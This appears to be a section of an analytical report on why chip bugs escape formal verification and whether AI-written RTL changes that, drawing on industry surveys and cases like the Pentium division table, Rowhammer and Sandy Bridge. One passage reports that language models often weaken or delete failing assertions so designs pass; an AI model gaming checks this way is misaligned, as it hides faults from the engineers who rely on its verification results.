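FPGA teams can correct a design by reprogramming the chip. Siemens reports that 98 percent of FPGA respondents to its survey had let at least one non-trivial bug into production. Teams may check less because bugs are easy to fix, though the survey can't establish the reason.

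### What causes the respins

Logic and functional errors have been the leading cause of respins throughout. In the 2022 edition, SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* ranks analog faults second, followed by power consumption, clocking and yield (the share of manufactured chips that work). *Analog surges as cause of IC respins* (Dempsey, 2020) reported that participants cited the tuning of analog circuits in 41 percent of cases, almost twice as often as in 2018. In 2022, nearly half of the designs with fewer than a million logic gates had respins because of analog problems. Equivalence and property checkers for digital logic could not have prevented those respins.

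Survey participants can name several causes for one respin, so the percentages add up to more than 100. Clarke's *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* reports that in 2024 the share of logic errors was stable or falling, while yield, reliability, safety and security problems were rising. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) adds firmware and timing as contributors, but still counts logic errors as a major one.

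The share of respins caused by a wrong specification is less clear. Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that, in the 2024 survey, 70 percent of respins were "design errors due to changes in the spec". This seems to merge two answers, because the 2022 edition listed design errors, the most common root cause of functional flaws, separately from changed, incorrect or incomplete specifications. So 70 percent is probably not the share due to specifications. The distinction matters for gating because equivalence checking can catch design errors but not mistakes in the specification.

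Siemens says the use of formal verification is growing, and according to Clarke, projects that used it in 2024 reported fewer respins. Companies that can afford formal specialists probably have better verification in general, so the tools may explain only part of the reduction. First-silicon success could also fall even as formal methods spread, because most teams apply them to selected blocks and not to the interactions between blocks. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) argues that the hardest failures now arise in those interactions, among hardware, firmware, power management and workloads that separate teams have checked individually.

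### Five ways past a proof

The survey's categories describe what went wrong in the chip, but for gating it matters more why the checks missed it. Companies almost never publish their proof logs, so for some of the reasons below, the best public example is a fault that a check with that weakness would have missed, though there is no evidence that anyone ran such a check.

**Some bugs reach silicon because no one formally verified the block that contains them.** For example, Intel relied on tests to check the Pentium's division table, and those tests did not reach the five incorrect entries.

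Some bugs reach silicon because the property or reference used in verification was wrong. Spectre is the clearest case, since the instruction sets used as the reference did not define what information a processor may leak.

**A bounded proof can miss bugs that appear only after its bound.** In 2023, AMD disclosed that a core in its second-generation EPYC server processors could hang about 1,044 days after the last reset because it failed to wake from a sleep state. At a reference clock of 100 MHz, that is about 9 million billion ticks. The queue proof described earlier took five hours to reach a bound of 32. AMD hasn't said whether it ran a property checker on this logic. A full proof, or a bounded one that let the timers start at any value, might have found the fault.

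**An assumption was false.** Proofs about processors usually assume that memory returns the value last written to it. *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2014) showed that repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip can change bits in neighboring rows. The experiments produced such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules tested. The effect, now called Rowhammer, lets one program corrupt another's data even if the processor is flawless. Its cause is physical, so it could also go in the next category, but it is listed here because it violates an assumption of the proofs.

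In January 2011, Intel stopped shipping a support chip for its Sandy Bridge processors because a physical fault could cause some of the chip's disk-drive ports to degrade over time. A transistor in the clock circuitry leaked too much current. The logic was correct, and the ports worked when the chips were new. Intel expected to spend $700 million on repairs and replacements and to lose $300 million in revenue.

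Both of Intel's expensive escapes came from very small parts of the design, five table cells in one and a transistor in the other. But this list is biased towards faults that customers noticed. The Wilson survey mostly counts bugs that engineers found in the laboratory and fixed in a respin, and hardly any of those are public.

### Whether AI-written designs change the mix

There appear to be no published figures on escaped bugs in AI-written RTL, so the evidence here comes from the experiments in earlier sections. They suggest that the second and fourth reasons will become more common. When an engineer writes the properties and a designer writes the RTL, they can misread the specification in different ways, and the failed proof exposes the disagreement. When one model writes both, it is more likely to repeat the same misreading, so the proof can pass. Nie and colleagues found that models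 often weaken or delete assertions that fail, and a harness with a bad assumption can let almost any circuit pass.

AI agents could either reduce or increase the number of bugs that escape because nobody wrote properties for a block, since they make properties easier to write but also produce more blocks. The limits of bounded proofs may matter somewhat less, because language models can already supply helper assertions that turn some of these proofs into full ones. Physical faults like the one in the Sandy Bridge support chip should depend little on whether a person or an AI wrote the RTL.

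### Cheaper checking against more code

Harry Foster, who leads the Siemens survey, is optimistic about AI in verification. In a comment on Semiconductor Engineering's *Tape-Out Failures Are The Tip Of The Iceberg*, he argued that small, specialized AI tools already help engineers complete coverage, sort bugs and choose which tests to rerun, and that even modest gains in these tasks save significant time and money. On this view, verification teams have always had more to check than they had time for, so they use every hour a tool saves to find bugs.

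The article he was responding to, by Brian Bailey, instead blames AI for much of the fall in first-silicon success, because it puts companies under pressure to build more ambitious chips quickly without a comparable gain in verification productivity. After readers objected, Bailey conceded in the comments that the survey does not identify a cause. Matt Graham of Cadence told the same publication that some companies have gone from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year, and that nobody is hiring enough people to match.

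If agents increase the number of blocks a company makes without reducing the faults in each, its checks must catch a larger share of faults to keep the number that escape from rising. For example, if a company makes 100 blocks a year with 10 faults each and its checks catch 99 percent of them, 10 faults escape. If agents raise the output to 400 blocks and better checks catch 99.5 percent, 20 escape. The checks would have to catch 99.75 percent to keep the number at 10.

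This arithmetic is too pessimistic where there is a trusted reference. A sound equivalence proof catches every functional difference it covers, however many rewrites the agent submits, and nobody has to read them. The pessimism is much better justified for new blocks, where a person must first approve the properties or the C++ model. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a person-day spent on one contract gave GPT-5.4 only about an hour and a half of work. At that rate, an engineer would have to approve five contracts in an eight-hour day to keep one agent busy, and would be tempted to approve them without much thought.

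The survey data from the last two years don't settle the dispute. Siemens' *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) reports that 82.8 percent of participants use AI in verification beyond pilot projects, but only 9.0 percent describe it as broadly integrated. The definition of AI includes older machine learning and optimization methods, so the first figure is weak evidence about language models. Participants most often reported better productivity and faster debugging as benefits, as Foster would predict. The same edition recorded 5 percent first-silicon success, but that share had already fallen to 24 percent in 2022, before language models could have had much effect on chip projects.

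Siemens could get much closer to an answer by also asking in the 2028 edition, for each respin, whether a person or a model wrote the faulty block and what the team had proved about it before tape-out.
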